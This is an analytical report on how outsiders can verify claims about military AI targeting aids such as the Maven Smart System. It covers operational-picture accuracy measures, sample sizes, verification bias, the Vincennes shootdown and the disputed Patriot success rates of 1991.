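# How outsiders verify claims about military AI decision-support systems whose data are secret

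## What the systems do, what is claimed for them and who can check

A military decision-support system is software that processes data and gives staff assessments, options or recommended targets, while a person formally decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a wider definition that includes any computerised tool whose output informs a human decision. Such tools date from the 1970s. Early ones ran on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Newer ones learn patterns from large volumes of data, which lets them pick vehicles out of satellite images or summarise intercepted messages.

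Much of the systems' output goes into an operational picture, a shared display that identifies forces and objects and shows where they are. Staff call it a common operational picture when several units see the same one. Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003) quotes the Pentagon's official definition, "a single identical display" shared by more than one command. Sõnaveeb's *COP*, an entry in an Estonian terminology database, lists that wording beside a looser definition, a picture tailored to each user from common data. Under the looser definition, two headquarters may be looking at different displays, so anyone who wants to check "the picture" has to ask whose display is meant.

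Each entry in the picture is a track, which represents one object believed to exist and gives a position and an identity for it. A track can be wrong. For example, it can stay on the screen after the truck has driven off, or a bus can be labelled as a missile launcher.

Armed forces and their suppliers make big claims about these systems, and outsiders can see very little of the data behind them. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled command and targeting platform, is a good first example because officials have talked about it more than most.

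### From a satellite image to a strike

The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, written by a targeting officer at the US Army corps, describes how the corps searched satellite images for military equipment as of about mid-2023. A commercial or government satellite captured an image of an area with an ordinary camera or imaging radar. A computer-vision model then searched the image for objects it could recognise, such as launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. Each match appeared as a detection on a map layer that the whole staff could see. An analyst accepted or rejected it, and developers used those decisions to improve the model.

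So far the identification of the launcher is tentative and rests on one sensor. Software then combines the detection with other reports about the same place, a step called fusion. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites reporting by Katrina Manson of Bloomberg that the system's installation at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an invented but realistic example that includes intercepted calls between commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and social media posts by civilians who have noticed troops moving. Combining these reports makes the identification firmer if they all concern one site, but if the software has joined reports about different things, several weak clues look like one strong one.

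Staff then compare the candidate with the commander's pre-approved rules on which targets matter most, how good the information must be and how to attack. Candidates that meet the rules go to a "Target Workbench" inside Maven, where staff rank them and send them to an artillery unit's fire-control system or publish them as tracks for other forces. The corps did both in an exercise in January 2023, when an artillery brigade in Nevada fired live rounds at targets from the workbench and a B-52 bomber dropped live bombs in North Carolina on a target whose track it had received through an air operations centre.

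More recent versions also propose the weapon. According to CSIS, a user can compare nearby aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the attack from the same screen. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, narrated part of this process as "left click, right click, left click" in a public demonstration in March 2026. After a strike, analysts examine new imagery of the site, and the system can store their damage assessment.

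Most of this chain is normally secret. The inputs are sensor feeds, intelligence files and databases that are classified or commercially confidential. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee discloses that his teams added new signals-intelligence sources during the war with Iran, but not which ones. The model's training data and error rates usually stay with the force and its contractors. Its outputs, the tracks and target lists, are largely on classified networks, as are the logs of who accepted which detection and when. In the corps's June 2023 exercise, the record of how analysts handled thousands of detections went to an Army laboratory and to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes many of the models.

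Official assessments of strike damage are usually secret, but craters, wreckage, funerals and phone videos are not. Much outside checking therefore starts with the results of a strike and tries to work backwards to the decisions that led to it.

### Maven since 2017

Project Maven began with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), which Deputy Secretary Robert Work signed on 26 April. At first, the project was meant only to help analysts get through drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. An official 2017 account on the Department of War website refers to millions of hours of footage and an immediate focus on 38 classes of object.

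Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor and built the Smart System. Since then, "Maven" can mean either the whole programme, including recognition models that other companies supply, or only Palantir's platform, which displays what those models find. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, counted at least 21 software and AI companies involved in the platform's development. A report that "Maven got it wrong" could therefore refer to an error in one firm's detector, an intelligence agency's database or Palantir's display.

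Maven's funding and user base grew quickly. The ceiling on its contract rose from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the system a program of record, a formal acquisition programme with steadier funding, by the end of September. By then it had more than 100,000 users, according to a senior official's conference remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened it to commands across the service, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Poland has since agreed to pay about $300 million for its own version, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*.

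Even the reported user counts are hard to reconcile. At the end of March 2026, Manson put the number of accounts at more than 25,000. In May, Stanley reported over 50,000 users after a fourfold increase. In September, the official at Harper's conference said that there had already been about 50,000 in January. Perhaps one person was counting accounts and another active users. Nobody defined what they were counting, even though the number of users is one of the least sensitive facts about the system.

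### Four kinds of claim

It helps to ask what exactly an official or a company is claiming, because claims that sound alike need different evidence.

The easiest claim to check is that a force used a system at all. Contracts, memos, training notices and testimony can establish this, and they have for Maven in the Iran war. But proof that a force used a system in a war doesn't show that it used the system in a particular strike. CSIS writes that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson, in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), cautioned that the total was not due to AI alone. The help could have ranged from finding a target nobody knew about to displaying one that had been on a list for ten years.

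A claim that a system is accurate needs more. It needs ground truth: what was really there, established independently of the system. With ground truth an examiner can work out precision, the share of a system's positive outputs (tracks or flagged targets) that are correct. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the population searched. Suppose that an image divides into a million patches and that 100 of them contain a launcher. A detector that finds 95 of the 100, and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the empty patches, will raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Its precision is below 1 per cent, although a brochure could truthfully advertise a 95 per cent detection rate. (A whole operational picture needs further measures, which the next section takes up.)

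Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can sift data faster, "and often more accurately, than any analyst alone", but gave no figure. The public evidence is anecdotal. Manson describes an early case in which Microsoft aimed to tell men, women and children apart, found this too hard and settled for two classes, people and vehicles. Soldiers told Probasco's team that an algorithm's performance had slipped when the weather changed, and that developers then improved it. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that a deputy commander of the XVIII Airborne Corps gave the system a "C" around 2024. These accounts are useful hints about where the problems lie, but none is a measurement and all are old by the standards of this software.

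Some claims are about what a system caused or prevented. Stanley's statement credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. To test that, one would have to know how many they would have struck without the software, and the United States has bombed a great many targets in earlier wars. Stanley also says that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds" and, elsewhere in the statement, that the time to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. Both may be true of different tasks, but the statement gives no baseline for either that an outsider could examine.

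The best public comparison I would point to, if a report could point, is Probasco's.

She writes that in the corps's exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This result concerns efficiency against practice targets and doesn't show how many of the correct targets a force would hit in a war.

The effect of these systems on civilians is also disputed. The ICRC accepts that well-designed decision-support systems may help to reduce civilian harm, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Palantir had made civilian protection its leading argument in Washington. Critics fear the systems will increase the harm, and the Pentagon has investigated whether Maven played a part in the 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Counting strikes does not show whether the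 systems reduce or increase civilian harm.

The last kind of claim is that a human really decided. In a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the software has already shaped the choice by the time a person sees it, and that people under time pressure tend to trust what the screen shows. They don't dispute that a person formally approves the target.

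A signature does not show how carefully the approver reviewed a recommendation. An examiner would also want to know what the approver saw, how long they took, whether they consulted anything outside the system and how often they said no. A low refusal rate could mean either rubber-stamping or good recommendations, so the time taken is more informative. Probasco reports that army leaders hoped for 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. Split evenly among a cell of 20 people, that would give each decision 72 seconds of one person's attention. No public evidence shows how long approvals took in Iran.

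### Who can see what

Most journalists and academics have no access to classified records, so they work from interviews, budgets, demonstrations and the evidence strikes leave behind. Wood and colleagues admit that writing about the more secret systems took educated guesswork. A few outsiders are invited to see more. Probasco's team watched a development exercise in June 2023 and interviewed people who had built and used the system, but judged its details inappropriate to publish. CSIS read unpublished Palantir documents. Such access is valuable, but it creates a selection effect because hosts choose the exercises and documents, and they are unlikely to choose ones that show a system performing badly.

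The CSIS explainer, the fullest public account of Maven, concludes that the platform can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. Its evidence is that users can validate the AI's labels in the interface, which shows that checking is possible but not that busy users do it well.

Suppliers see more, but they are not outside observers, they have a product to sell, and their view is also partial. The Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data that belongs to the Pentagon (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). A company that provides one recognition model may never learn what happened to a detection after the model produced it. Poland's defence minister has promised that all keys, servers and information will stay with the Polish military. This arrangement protects Polish secrets and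 presumably also limits what Palantir could vouch for.

Cleared auditors, such as a state audit office or a commission of inquiry, have legal access to classified records and no stake in the product. They can check more than other outsiders can, but only what the force has measured and recorded. In April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office examined the Pentagon's wider plan to connect sensors and weapons across the services, of which Maven is now a core part. According to CSIS, it found that the Pentagon had not yet set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them.

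### Why the data is secret, and why people want it checked

Armed forces have serious reasons for secrecy. The ICRC warns that opponents may try to deceive an AI system by tampering with its data or exploiting its weaknesses. If an army published how often its model misses a launcher under netting, the enemy would learn how well netting hides launchers. If it listed its intercept sources, enemy commanders would know which radios to stop using. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, adds that states fear losing a technical edge to rivals, and concludes that thorough auditing will probably happen inside armed forces and is unlikely to be possible from outside.

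But these systems help decide whom a state kills, and the law holds people responsible for those decisions. Marijan notes that Israel's assurances about human involvement in its targeting in Gaza did not satisfy people alarmed by press reports. The systems also require a lot of public money. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform. Stanley told the subcommittee that the question was no longer whether the technology works but how to extend it to more than three million users. Legislators who have seen no error rate can reasonably think that whether it works is still an open question.

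Secrecy and outside scrutiny conflict less often than is usually argued. The reasons for secrecy are strongest for live feeds, intelligence sources and specific weaknesses, and much weaker for a definition of "user" or the number of recommendations that staff rejected in a war that has ended. In practice, officials tend not to distinguish so carefully. When DefenseScoop asked in spring 2026 whether Maven's change to a program of record might disrupt its use, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment, citing operational security. Palantir referred questions about Maven to the Pentagon.

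## What a fair test of an operational picture requires

Two numbers are enough to score a detector on a single image: the share of launchers it found and the share of its alarms that were right. An operational picture is harder to score because it can be wrong in more ways. It covers many kinds of object, changes by the minute and appears on many screens.

Air defence has a well-developed scoring system, partly because a crew that misreads its screen may shoot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Around 2000 the Pentagon was working towards a "single integrated air picture", in which every ship, missile battery and radar aircraft would see the same tracks. It needed agreed measures of progress, and the SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defines them in words and formulas. The formulas were written for aircraft and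 cruise missiles, but most also work for ground vehicles.

### Two hundred objects

Suppose an area contains 200 real objects and the picture shows 190 tracks. Of these tracks, 170 each match a different real object, and 160 of those 170 carry the right identity. The other 20 tracks don't match any real object.

A supplier could advertise this picture as 94 per cent accurate, because 160 of the 170 tracked objects have the right name. (India has claimed the same figure for its AI in the fighting of May 2025.) The supplier would be using an official measure, since the task force calculates identification correctness over tracked objects only. But completeness, the share of real objects that appear in the picture, is 85 per cent, and false tracks make up 10.5 per cent of the display. The picture shows and correctly names only 160 of the 200 real objects, or 80 per cent.

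The picture contains 60 errors: 30 missing objects, 20 false tracks and 10 wrong names. The 94 per cent figure reflects only the 10 wrong names.

Whether those ten objects lower the score depends on how the scorer treats the label "unknown". The task force sorts tracked objects into four states: correct, incorrect, not identified, and ambiguous. An object is ambiguous if one of its tracks has the right identity and another has a wrong one. If all ten doubtful objects are labelled "unknown", correctness is still 94 per cent. But the Pentagon's requirement for combat identification, as the task force interprets it, counts only objects to which the system has given an identity, so by that standard the same picture scores 100 per cent. A supplier can raise this second figure by having the software identify the easy objects and leave the hard ones unknown, so anyone judging an accuracy rate needs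 to know which objects it counts.

An average can also hide large differences between conditions. Of the 170 tracked objects, 150 might be in open country and 20 in a town. If 147 of those in the open and 13 of those in the town have the right name, accuracy is 98 per cent in the open and 65 per cent in the town, where a wrong name is more likely to get civilians killed.

### The standard measures

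The task force lists eight attributes and measures some of them in two ways. The table gives the main calculations and their results for the 200-object example, assuming the ten identification errors are wrong names.

| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Real objects with at least one track ÷ all real objects | 85% |
| Spurious tracks | Tracks that match no object ÷ all tracks | 10.5% |
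| Ambiguity | Tracks that match an object ÷ objects tracked | 1.0 (perfect) |
| Identification completeness | Tracked objects with some identity ÷ objects tracked | 100% |
| Identification correctness | Tracked objects with the right identity ÷ objects tracked | 94% |
| Identification ambiguity | Tracked objects with both right and wrong labels ÷ objects tracked | 0% |
| Continuity | Changes of track number per unit of tracking time; longest unbroken track as a share of the object's time in the area | Needs a record over time |
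| Position and velocity error | Root-mean-square difference between track and object | Needs measured positions |
| Commonality | Tracks that all users hold with the same number, position and identity ÷ tracks that at least one user holds | Needs other users' displays |

A root-mean-square error squares each error before averaging, so a few bad tracks can raise it sharply. If nine tracks are 10 metres off and one is a kilometre off, the average error is 109 metres and the root-mean-square error is 316 metres.

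By 2006 the Pentagon had adopted five of the eight attributes as formal requirements, according to programme slides by Fairbairn (2006). The other three, position and velocity accuracy, identification ambiguity and commonality, remained only as measures of performance. Where the task force quotes the requirements, placeholders such as "XX%" appear instead of the numbers, so the public can see how the Pentagon would score a picture but not the score it required.

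The formulas also leave the scorer to choose the area, the kinds of object that count, the times at which to score and the user whose display is tested. The scorer must also decide how close a track must be to an object to count as a match. If the rule is loose, a false track beside a busy road will match some passing truck, and the scorer will count one fewer false track and perhaps one fewer missing object. Groups of objects also complicate matching. The task force was considering a rule that would let a single track marked as a formation of six match up to six aircraft. The same problem comes up constantly on land, where one symbol may stand for a whole artillery battery and completeness will depend on whether the scorer counts batteries or guns.

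Averaging scores over time can also hide failures in busy periods. If a picture shows both objects present in each of 23 quiet hours, but only 100 of the 200 present in one busy hour, a plain average of the hourly scores gives 98 per cent completeness. The task force weights each period by the number of objects in it, which gives 59 per cent. This figure is more useful because systems tend to fail when they are busy. *The Single Integrated Air Picture* (Masinsin, 2000) describes a US Marine Corps air defence centre that could hold 250 tracks and discarded any more that arrived.

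Track continuity, meaning that each object keeps the same track number, matters because people use those numbers to ask each other questions. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was tracking Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas, under the number 4474. According to Cox (2018) in *The Fog of War*, the computer then linked the airliner to a track from another ship, the frigate Sides, under the number 4131, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, his crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the jet, but the airliner was still climbing when Vincennes shot it down. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, treats the swapped numbers as only one possible explanation for the crew's confusion about the flight path. If the swap did mislead them, a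 snapshot of the screen would not have exposed the fault, because both tracks could have had the right position, height and speed.

Disagreement between displays is easier to spot, at least for someone who has both. Masinsin gives an example in which track 1057 appeared as hostile on one unit's screen and as unknown on a radar aircraft's. Duplicate tracks often result from small misalignments. If two radars' north references differ by 0.005 radians (about 0.3 degrees), they will place an aircraft 300 kilometres away at points 1.5 kilometres apart, and the software may treat these as two aircraft.

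The operational picture in a large US exercise in 1999 was scored on commonality, completeness, continuity and clarity, which here means the absence of duplicate tracks. The scores are classified, so Masinsin could publish only his own traffic-light grades, which were yellow (a minor handicap to the mission) for completeness and red (a significant handicap) for clarity. Outsiders can learn from these grades that duplicate tracks were a serious problem, but can't use them to compare the 1999 picture with a later one.

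### When a correct entry goes stale

The task force considered measuring delay separately but decided against it because late data already lowers the other scores. A new aircraft is missing from the picture until the report arrives, a moving one drifts away from its last known position, and users who receive the update at different times see different pictures. This reasoning is sound as long as the scorer compares each track with the object's current position. If the scorer instead uses the object's position when the sensor last detected it, a picture full of old data can still score highly.

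Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher at 10:00 and an analyst identifies it correctly. The launcher drives off at 10:20, but its track is still on the screen at 11:00. The entry is now false, although nobody made a mistake at 10:00. If the launcher has moved farther than the matching distance, this one delay has produced two errors, a spurious track and a missing object. Such errors can build up quickly. If one in ten of the remaining parked vehicles leaves each hour and nobody updates the list, an entirely correct list will be only 53 per cent correct after six hours.

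The task force expected delay to have only a second-order effect on the scores for aircraft. That is plausible for objects that a radar detects again within seconds, but much less so for target lists that staff compile from satellite passes and old files, where an entry may stay until somebody thinks to remove it. An entry can also become outdated while its coordinates remain correct. A warehouse that held ammunition last year may shelter displaced families now, and a test of position error would not detect the change.

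A fair test therefore has to record the age of the latest observation behind each track, and check the object's identity as well as its position when someone uses the track. Few outsiders learn how old that observation is. Their own evidence is also limited to the time it was collected. A commercial satellite image of an empty field, taken two days after a strike, doesn't show that the field was empty when the operational picture placed a launcher there.

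### Three reports, one source

Combining sensors can catch some stale entries, since a second sensor may show that a launcher is no longer there. But a second report adds confidence only if it could have differed from the first.

Suppose that one candidate site in 100 holds a launcher, and that each of three sources flags 90 per cent of the sites with launchers and 10 per cent of the empty ones. A flag from one source raises the probability of a launcher from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. Flags from all three raise it to about 88 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated. If the second and third sources only repeat the first, the probability stays at about 8 per cent, even though the screen may still show three confirmations.

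Something like this happened with Flight 655. An operator on Vincennes picked up a military transponder signal, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and wrongly linked it to the airliner. A second ship, Sides, then received the F-14 label. Anyone who treated the two ships' labels as separate identifications would have counted the same mistake twice.

The captain of Sides, David Carlson, looked for independent evidence. He had his ship illuminate the aircraft with its missile radar, which should have made a fighter react, but the aircraft did not. His crew also detected no F-14 emissions and saw the aircraft climbing steadily, so he concluded that it was an airliner. Cox reports that Carlson did not pass this on because he assumed Vincennes had a better picture than his own.

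A high commonality score does not show that identities are correct, because a wrong identity that every user holds counts as agreement. For exercises without ground truth, the SIAP System Engineering Task Force suggests comparing users' pictures with each other or checking one picture for consistency over time. Both methods are worthwhile and can reveal duplicates and dropped tracks, but neither will find a mistake that everybody shares. Outside evidence calls for the same caution, since five news reports that rest on one official's briefing are a single source.

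### How many checks are enough

Testing is easier in civil aviation because airliners publicly broadcast their own positions. *Stone Soup* (2025), a paper named after an open-source tracking toolkit, used recorded broadcasts as ground truth, simulated what several sensors would have detected, added false returns and scored the resulting tracks, partly with the air-picture measure of position accuracy. The code is public, so anyone can repeat the test. European air traffic control also has a published surveillance standard, last revised in 2021, that sets the measures and the required performance. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, has developed tools to check systems against it.

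An enemy launcher does not broadcast its position, and its crew tries to hide it. Ground truth can be hard to establish even in a friendly exercise. The task force warns that when commercial flights cross the area, testers cannot always tell whether an unexplained track is false or belongs to an airliner that was not instrumented for the test.

Still, nobody has to check every track. A random sample will do, and it can be fairly small. Suppose that an examiner wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that more than 94 per cent of identifications are correct. If the true rate were only 94 per cent, the chance of drawing *n* correct ones in a row would be 0.94 multiplied by itself *n* times. After 48 checks this chance is 5.1 per cent, and after 49 it is 4.8 per cent. So 49 random checks without a single error are enough. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, give the general formula,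 in which *C* is the confidence level and *R* the success rate to be beaten:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

If there is one error in the 49 checks, the number required rises to 78. A picture that is 96 per cent accurate has only about a 14 per cent chance of passing all 49, so most pictures of that quality would need a longer test.

Estimating the rate takes more work than showing that it exceeds a minimum. MacEwan University's *Margin of Error and Sample Size Calculation for Proportion*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual formula, where *p* is the expected rate, *E* the acceptable margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

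n = p(1 − p)(z ÷ E)²

An examiner who expects a rate of 94 per cent and wants a margin of error of 3 percentage points needs 241 checks. Without an assumption about the rate, the examiner has to plan for the worst case, 50 per cent, and needs 1,068. These figures are for a large population, such as all the tracks on a force's screens over a month. For one snapshot of 170 tracked objects, the standard correction for small populations reduces 241 to about 100.

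Testing for rare errors takes far more checks. Showing that fewer than one identification in 10,000 is wrong takes almost 30,000 checks without an error. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. False identifications that lead to strikes may also be very rare per track but still happen often in a war with millions of tracks.

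This arithmetic assumes that the checks are random and independent. A thousand screenshots of the same parked truck are closer to one check than to a thousand. The checks must also cover representative conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) warns that AI models in service are certain to meet conditions that were absent from their training data. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) points out that testers who don't know how a system reaches its decisions can't safely extend a good result to conditions they haven't tried. A sample from a dry summer is therefore weak evidence of how the system performs in winter, and a sample from before the developers retrained the model may be weak evidence of how the current model performs.

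An examiner also needs a list from which to draw a random sample, and a full test needs two. Warehouse auditors, for example, pick items from the stock ledger and look for them on the shelves, then pick items from the shelves and look for them in the ledger. For an operational picture, the ledger is the complete list of tracks, and the shelves are the real objects. A force that saved its list of tracks could use it to measure precision. In a war, nobody has a complete list of the enemy's real objects, and outsiders normally don't have the list of tracks either.

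### The cases outsiders can see

Outsiders mostly see the places where the picture led to a strike or an interception. A false track leaves no public trace if staff dismissed it, or if they believed it but never attacked. Outsiders occasionally learn of an object that the picture missed, as when an undetected launcher fires, but they never learn of most such objects.

Medical researchers call this selection effect verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which doctors scan 500 patients for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent. But most patients with normal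 scans never had a biopsy. If the biopsied patients in each group were typical of their group, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, and the scan caught only 57 per cent of the cancers.

That correction rests on five patients. If the biopsies had found three cancers behind normal scans, the estimate would be 69 per cent, and if they had found eight, it would be 45 per cent. The paper's main finding is that the statistical corrections work badly when there are few such cases. Outside investigators of a military system are in an even worse position, because they have hardly any checks of places where the operational picture showed nothing.

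Courts face a similar problem when a decision prevents anyone from checking a prediction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes risk scores that predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial. If a judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have appeared. Similarly, when an officer rejects a recommended target, outsiders seldom learn what was there.

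Common corrections, like the methods in Arifin and Yusof's *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (2025), assume that data are "missing at random". This means that checked and unchecked cases are alike once the analyst has adjusted for the recorded facts. That is hard to believe of air strikes, because commanders use classified intelligence to choose among tracks, so the targets they strike differ from the rest in ways that outsiders can't adjust for. For decision-makers who knew more than the record contains, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial identification, which gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

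The range can be very wide. In the earlier example of a picture with 190 tracks, suppose the force strikes 40 of them. Investigators visit every site and find that 38 were correctly identified, a success rate of 95 per cent. They know nothing about the other 150 tracks, so precision for the whole picture could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if all of those were wrong, to 99 per cent, if all were right. The true figure in the example is 84 per cent. The visits put no useful limit on completeness, because the investigators don't know how many real objects there were.

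An outsider also can't fix this by lowering the observed rate by a few points, because the selection effects bias it in different directions. Staff probably strike the tracks they are surest of, and governments like to release videos of successful strikes, both of which make the picture look better than it is. Journalists and human rights groups concentrate on strikes that killed civilians, which makes it look worse.

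The Patriot air defence system's record in Iraq in 2003 shows how widely honest measures of the same errors can differ. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and, in two incidents, fired on coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate of friendly fire at 18 per cent of engagements, which matches two out of eleven. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), so the batteries fired on roughly one flight in 20,000. The board adds that some 60 batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate per observation far lower still.

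A pilot would want the rate per flight, while a commander deciding how far to trust a battery that is about to fire would want the 18 per cent figure. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, but nine is a small sample. Even if it were random, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the true engagement rate is above 72 per cent. The figures also don't show how often the Patriot display was wrong. The board's public summary gives no count of friendly aircraft that batteries misidentified without firing, and its full report is classified.

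## Video and ground damage: the dispute over Patriot in 1991

The dispute over Patriot's earlier use against Iraq, in the 1991 Gulf War, is the best-documented outside test of an automated system's logged successes. Patriot does more than a decision-support system, because its computer can choose targets and launch interceptors itself, but both work from a display of tracks. The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992) reports that on 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at the factory of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. Two physicists who later studied television footage of about half the engagements found no clear case of a destroyed warhead.

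Patriot's targets were Al-Husseins, Soviet Scud missiles that Iraq had lengthened to fly about twice as far. About 80 came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and by the Army's count Patriot engaged roughly 44 of them. These numbers come from *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), written by a six-member panel that the American Physical Society set up to examine the dispute.

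### How the computer logged a kill

A Patriot battery had one radar, a control station and eight launchers with four missiles each. When the radar found a Scud, the computer predicted its path and sent an interceptor up to meet it almost head-on. The radar followed both missiles, and the interceptor relayed the echoes it received from the Scud to the ground, where the computer kept correcting the interceptor's course. Close to the target, a small radar in the interceptor (the fuse) set off an explosive charge surrounded by about 900 pellets of 50 grams each.

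The Patriot interceptor had to burst within about 5 to 10 metres of the Scud's warhead, but did not have to touch the missile. Postol (1992), in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, compared the interceptor to a shotgun, whose pellets spread out as they fly. A burst 30 metres away is therefore one-ninth as likely to damage the target as one at 10 metres.

From the ground, a burst at 10 metres looks much the same as one at 300 metres, and Patriot's computer could not reliably distinguish them. It displayed a symbol when the interceptor's signal cut out at the predicted moment of detonation. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, this symbol was a "probable kill" indicator, which showed that the interceptor had exploded on schedule. Patriot's chief engineer told congressional auditors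 that the fuse could sense a target and detonate at up to six times the required distance, where the interceptor had little or no chance of destroying the warhead, and that the system would still record a kill. By Postol's rule, a burst at six times the required distance is 36 times less likely to do damage.

The interceptors also often pursued the wrong object. Many Al-Husseins broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere, and the warhead fell at the head of a stream of debris that included large pieces of fuel tank. The House committee found that batteries had fired at least 45 per cent of the war's 158 interceptors at debris or false targets. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told the committee that as early as Patriot's first day of operation in Israel, batteries reported hits on missiles that went on to explode on the ground.

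Good recordings might have settled the dispute within weeks. But according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the batteries had no built-in data recorders, and US commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, but Sullivan and colleagues write that they started late in the war and collected little data. Without a recorder, an operator could keep data from an engagement only by pressing a button for a printout, and most engagements left no continuous record.

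### From 96 to 59 per cent

Patriot's official success rate was 96 per cent in March 1991, or 45 Scuds out of 47. The official rate for the same few weeks of fighting fell to 69 per cent in May 1991 and to 59 per cent in April 1992, where it stayed.

The office that managed the Patriot programme produced the Army's assessment with help from Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 for analysis by April 1992. In February 1992 the project manager claimed success against about 70 per cent of the Scuds that threatened defended areas. A success meant that Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead, or diverted it so that it landed outside the area.

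GAO traced this claim to two documents, and Davis presented its findings to a congressional hearing on 7 April (*Operation Desert Storm*, 1992). One document was a spreadsheet that an Army manager had compiled from telephone calls to keep himself and his colleagues up to date. In several of the supporting notes, Patriot crews reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. Some entries had no supporting record. The manager said he had never meant the spreadsheet as an analysis of Patriot's performance.

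The second document was a draft report on craters in Saudi Arabia by a single engineer, who had spent 5 days there in February 1991 and 19 in March. He reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, and by then people had often filled in the craters and removed the wreckage. One photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank. The draft covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements, but the project manager had cited it for all of them.

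The draft's worst flaw was to assume that Patriot had destroyed a warhead in the air whenever nobody had found damage from it on the ground. Some units had never looked for damage, and the House committee notes that many of the Scuds came down in desert, sea or thinly populated country. This assumption could badly distort the score. For example, if Patriot had failed against all 28 Scuds it engaged over Saudi Arabia, but searchers had found the craters of only eight, counting the other 20 as kills would give a success rate of 71 per cent.

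Missing damage is better evidence in a city. Charles Zraket, a former president of the defence research company MITRE, told the hearing that a Scud carried enough explosive to demolish almost any house, so if a known impact point showed no such destruction, that proved the warhead had not exploded. This is reasonable for Tel Aviv, where Israeli teams searched quickly and systematically. Even there, an unexploded warhead isn't proof that Patriot disabled it, because some Scuds that nobody had engaged also failed to explode.

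Comparing the damage in Israel before and after Patriot arrived has done little to settle the dispute. Postol calculated that the damage had increased, though not by a statistically significant amount. Robert Stein of Raytheon used the same source data and found that casualties and destroyed buildings had fallen by between 33 and 57 per cent. There were only about 16 engagements over Israel, so one missile that hit an apartment block instead of a car park could change the result.

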